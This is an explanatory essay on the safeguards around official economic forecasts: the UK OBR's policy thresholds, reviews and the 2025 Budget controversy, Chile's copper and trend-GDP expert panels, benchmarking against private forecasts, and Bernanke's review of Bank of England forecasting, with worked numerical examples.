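The OBR now counts a policy only if it changes output by at least 0.1 per cent by the fifth year. In the example, fewer than one of the 20 policies would pass on average, and the expected error would fall to about 0.05 per cent. When the OBR applied this threshold to the 19 measures it had already counted, only six passed. However, the threshold also excludes real but small effects, which could add up.

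Hughes and Chote disagreed about how far the OBR should trust the government's spending plans. Hughes said that in recent years higher departmental spending had accounted for all of the error in borrowing forecasts four and five years ahead, because the other errors cancelled out. He welcomed the OBR's new legal right to replace departments' plans with a more realistic figure. Chote warned against predicting what future governments will do, because doing so would draw the OBR into politics. Hughes's approach would probably give more accurate borrowing forecasts. But if the OBR assumed that ministers would break their promises, its forecast could no longer be used to test whether those promises met the fiscal rules.

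Governments can also bypass an independent forecaster. In September 2022 the UK government announced tax cuts worth more than 1 per cent of GDP without an OBR forecast. Parliament has since passed a "fiscal lock", which allows the OBR to produce a forecast on its own initiative when a government makes a decision of that size. Chote supports the aim but points out that a forecast takes weeks of work by officials in many departments, who have other duties.

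*The OBR* (Curtice, Smith and Stone, 2026), written for the Resolution Foundation, cites evidence that independent fiscal institutions reduce governments' borrowing costs. Part of that link may arise because governments that already care about their credibility are more likely to create such institutions.

### Chile's expert panels

A government can also produce the forecast itself but give outsiders the judgements that are easiest to abuse. Chile has done this since it adopted a target for its structural budget balance in 2000. Calculating that balance requires estimates of trend GDP and the long-run price of copper, the country's main export. Nobody can observe either, and a minister who wants to spend more could claim that a boom in copper prices is permanent. Two panels of outside experts make these estimates instead.

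Each member of the copper panel predicts the average price over the next ten years. The finance ministry discards the highest and lowest figures and averages the rest, so one extreme member has little influence. If five members predict 2.6, 2.8, 2.9, 3.0 and 4.2 dollars a pound, the simple average is 3.1 but the trimmed average is 2.9. For trend GDP, the experts predict the growth of investment, the labour force and productivity, and the ministry puts the averages into a formula.

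Frankel, whose study of 33 countries found Chile's budget forecasts too pessimistic on average, gives the expert panels much of the credit. When copper prices soared in the mid-2000s, the experts treated most of the rise as temporary. The rule then required the government to save most of the extra revenue, and those savings helped pay for a large stimulus in 2009.

Chile's record since then has been weaker. After several years of high prices, the copper panel raised its long-run estimate to about 3 dollars a pound, but by 2016 copper was selling for about 2.20. The estimate was closer to the average price from 2013 to 2022, which was about 3 dollars, or roughly 2.80 after allowing for inflation. But while copper was cheap, the rule let the government spend as if prices would soon recover.

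The panels also cover only part of the budget. Governments have relaxed the target for the structural balance several times, and the finance ministry still forecasts tax revenue. In 2024 the structural deficit exceeded its target by more than 1 per cent of GDP, largely because revenue fell short of the ministry's forecast. Public debt has risen from below 5 per cent of GDP before the financial crisis to about 40 per cent. Chile set up a fiscal council in 2019 to monitor the parts of the process that the panels do not cover.

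### Outside forecasts as a benchmark

Comparing an official forecast with private ones needs no new institution. Frankel and Schreger found that when a government's forecast was unusually optimistic compared with private forecasts made at the same time, it was more likely to prove too optimistic. The gap is therefore a warning before the actual figures are known. They conclude that using private forecasts in preparing the budget would probably reduce the errors in governments' deficit forecasts.

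A parliament could go further and require the OBR to adopt the median of outside forecasts. On productivity this would probably have forced an earlier cut, since other forecasters had already moved. But a set of medians need not be consistent. Suppose that three forecasters predict growth in employment and in output per worker, which add up to growth in GDP:

| Forecaster | Employment | Output per worker | GDP |
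|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| B | 0.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Median | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The medians for employment and output per worker add up to 1.1 per cent, but the median for GDP is 1.5 per cent. The OBR would have to choose which figure to use, and the choice would change its forecast of tax receipts.

Outside forecasters are free to ignore stated policy, and few forecast wages, profits and spending in the detail that a tax forecast needs. They also read the OBR's forecasts, so the median of their forecasts would partly reflect the figures it was supposed to correct. If the median determined how much the government could spend, ministers would also have a reason to pressure the economists who produced it.

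Finally, outside forecasters can all be wrong together. Van Reenen (2026) calculates in *Budget 2026* that output per worker has grown by 1.6 per cent a year since Labour came to power in 2024. If that continues, the OBR's 2025 cut will have moved its forecast towards a consensus that was too pessimistic.

Tying the forecast to a mechanical rule would avoid the risk of political pressure, but it would also stop forecasters from using what they know, such as the OBR's reasons for distrusting the survey data on productivity in mid-2025.

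Both benchmarks are more useful as a check on the committee's judgement than as a replacement for it. Castle and colleagues want the OBR to use their rule as a check. The committee would still make the decision but would have to explain any large gap between its judgement and the benchmarks, though its explanations could become routine.

### Recording judgements at the Bank of England

Forecasters can learn from their adjustments only if they have a record of what the model predicted and why anyone changed it. Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, describes how difficult this was at the Bank. Staff started each quarter by updating the previous forecast. They and the Monetary Policy Committee then added judgements, usually on top of those from earlier rounds. If a committee adds 0.2 points to its wage forecast every quarter for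 two years, the total adjustment reaches 1.6 points, even though nobody proposed an adjustment that large.

Staff recorded these judgements but could not easily use the records to explain errors. Some important software was out of date, and staff often had to copy results from one model to another by hand. The main model, COMPASS, had significant shortcomings. Staff were so busy with the current forecast that they had little time to maintain the models. Survey respondents in the departments that contributed to the forecast had spent an average of about three years in their current role, partly because many thought changing jobs was the best way to win promotion.

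Bernanke wanted the Bank to be able to divide each error into parts due to conditioning assumptions, judgement and the model. An invented example shows how this works:

| Inflation, per cent | |
|---|---|
| Model forecast, with assumed energy prices | 2.5 |
| Published forecast, after judgement | 2.0 |
| Model forecast, rerun with actual energy prices | 4.2 |
| Outturn | 5.0 |

The published forecast was 2.0 and the outcome was 5.0, so the forecast was 3 points too low. The model's original forecast was 2.5, and its forecast using actual energy prices was 4.2. Energy prices therefore account for 1.7 points of the error (4.2 − 2.5), the committee's judgement for 0.5 (2.5 − 2.0) and the model for the remaining 0.8 (5.0 − 4.2). Without the two model forecasts, the committee could blame the whole error on energy.

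The calculation needs the original version of the model, the assumptions and every judgement, so the Bank has to save them when it makes the forecast. A single error is also weak evidence of whether a judgement was sensible, because a good decision can turn out badly. Only errors that repeat over many forecast rounds are strong evidence, and by then the economy may have changed.

The Bank's forecasts had become much less accurate, but so had those of the six other central banks in the comparison, and Bernanke did not find that the Bank's weaknesses had made its forecasts worse than its peers'. He thought global shocks were the main cause and any faults in method were common to central banks in general. The case for better software and records therefore depends on what the Bank could learn from them, since there is no evidence yet that they would have prevented the errors of 2021 to 2023.

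Aikman and Barwell's *The Bernanke Review* collects responses from economists who follow the Bank of England. Many asked how the Bank had let its models and data systems deteriorate so badly. The journalist Chris Giles blamed its management and governance, and David Hendry and John Muellbauer asked why it needed such basic advice.

The main disagreement was about fan charts, the shaded bands the Bank publishes to show the range of likely outcomes. Bernanke recommended replacing them with alternative scenarios because he thought they had weak foundations and told the public little. Charles Goodhart, a former member of the Monetary Policy Committee, replied that the choice of scenarios would be even more arbitrary. Aikman made the stronger objection that outsiders can check over time whether outcomes fall inside the bands as often as they should, but cannot easily check a scenario. The studies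 of the committee's judgements about variance and skew relied on such forecasts, so publishing only scenarios would remove one of the few ways outsiders can test the Bank's judgement about uncertainty.

Several contributors wanted the staff to be responsible for the forecast. At the Bank of Canada, staff present a complete forecast, and the policymakers then publish their own. Anyone who could see both could measure what the policymakers' judgement added, but the staff forecast is not public. A staff forecast also contains judgement of its own, as the Federal Reserve's does.

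The Bank has adopted some of Bernanke's ideas. In May 2025 it published two scenarios for inflation alongside its central forecast, and since November 2025 the minutes of its policy meetings have included a short statement from each committee member. In January 2026 it published a new evaluation of its forecasts, which Chote compared to the OBR's. These changes mostly concern what the Bank tells the public. Rebuilding the models will take longer, and Bernanke expected the Bank to do it in stages.

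### Reviews of the OBR

By law, the OBR's non-executive members must appoint someone to review its work at least once every five years (HM Treasury, *Office for Budget Responsibility*, 2025). For the third review, published in February 2025, they chose Laura van Geest, a former head of the Dutch CPB. She concluded that the OBR "emerges stronger from the period" (OBR, *External reviews*). Her 11 recommendations covered its independence, its models and data systems, and its communications. The OBR says it has carried out those on independence and is working on the rest (OBR, *Third external review response and implementation plan*).

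A reviewer from another forecasting body understands the work and can ask informed questions. But the OBR's own board chooses the reviewer, and a review every five years is too infrequent to catch a mistaken judgement while it still matters. The OBR cut its productivity forecast nine months after a favourable review.

The Treasury Committee opened a wider inquiry in December 2025, and its September 2026 report rejected any fundamental change to the OBR's position or independence. In the committee's *Don't shoot the messenger* (2026), its chair, Meg Hillier, blamed the OBR's apparent power on chancellors who leave themselves very small margins against their own fiscal rules.

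Davies (2026) argues in *headroom on the headroom* that fiscal policy has been worse since the OBR began work in 2010. He says the margin against a five-year target swings at random from one forecast to the next, and governments respond by repeatedly cutting and restoring investment plans, which wastes money. Chote and Hughes accept that small margins make policy unstable, but they blame ministers for the size of the margins. Both accounts may be right. A larger margin would absorb more of the swings, but as long as governments treat the target as pass or fail, small changes in judgement will sometimes decide whether they meet it.

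The committee also recommended an additional ten-year forecast, which would not count towards the fiscal rules. Douglas Elmendorf, a former director of the US Congressional Budget Office, supported the idea because many investments take more than five years to pay off. Chote doubted that governments would want to set out their tax and spending policies so far ahead. A longer forecast would also give more room for optimism, because an error in forecast productivity growth would affect output about twice as much after ten years as after five.

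### The pressure on the OBR in 2025

Several of these safeguards came under strain during the forecast for the November 2025 Budget. The OBR told the Treasury in August that it would cut its productivity forecast. Over the next three months, newspapers repeatedly reported anonymous briefings about what the OBR was doing and which taxes would rise.

Hughes thought these reports threatened the OBR's reputation, and wrote to Hillier to correct them. He denied that the OBR had kept changing its mind, and said it had settled all its main economic judgements at the start. He also denied that the forecast had improved at the last minute, which some reports in November had given as the reason the Chancellor, Rachel Reeves, dropped a planned rise in income tax rates. He rejected a suggestion that the OBR had colluded with the Treasury over the dates it used to measure market interest rates. It had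 chosen them in the summer, before anyone could know which dates would help.

Early in November, Reeves warned publicly that weaker productivity would make the Budget harder, although the OBR had already told her she was on course to meet her main target with £4 billion to spare. Critics said she had exaggerated the problem to justify tax rises. Reeves replied that £4 billion was far too small a margin and that she had been open about wanting a larger one.

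Both accounts are consistent with the published figures. The OBR did cut its productivity forecast, but higher wages and inflation offset the effect on tax receipts, so someone who mentioned only the cut could mislead without saying anything false. Hughes said that he could not judge other people's motives. He complained about what people said about the forecast, but did not accuse ministers of trying to change it. He resigned on 1 December because outsiders had been able to open the OBR's report on its website before the Chancellor's speech, not because of the forecast.

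Choosing the dates for interest rates in advance was a valuable protection against bias. Suppose a forecaster could wait and pick the most favourable of five separate periods, and average interest rates varied between them with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points. The rate in the best period would typically be about 0.23 points below the average of the five. Using the OBR's 2026 estimate of £16 billion for each percentage point, that would improve the budget by nearly £4 billion, as much as the margin Reeves had before her new measures.

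People arguing over that margin also overstated its importance. If forecast errors are normally distributed, with the spread implied by the OBR's October 2026 estimate of the chance of success, a £4 billion margin gives a 52 per cent chance of meeting the target, and the £22 billion margin in the final Budget gives 59 per cent.

Some countries publish the forecast before new measures well ahead of the budget, which leaves less room for selective briefing. Hughes noted that the UK publishes everything on one day, which keeps the process short and lets people see the whole picture at once. The government chose a smaller change and will test itself against its fiscal rules once a year instead of twice, according to The Week's *How the Office for Budget Responsibility became a lightning rod for criticism*, although the OBR will still publish two forecasts. Small revisions will force ministers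 into decisions less often, but the incentive to influence the forecast used for the test will be at least as strong. Hughes saw much less speculation before the March 2026 forecast and thought the government had learned from the episode.
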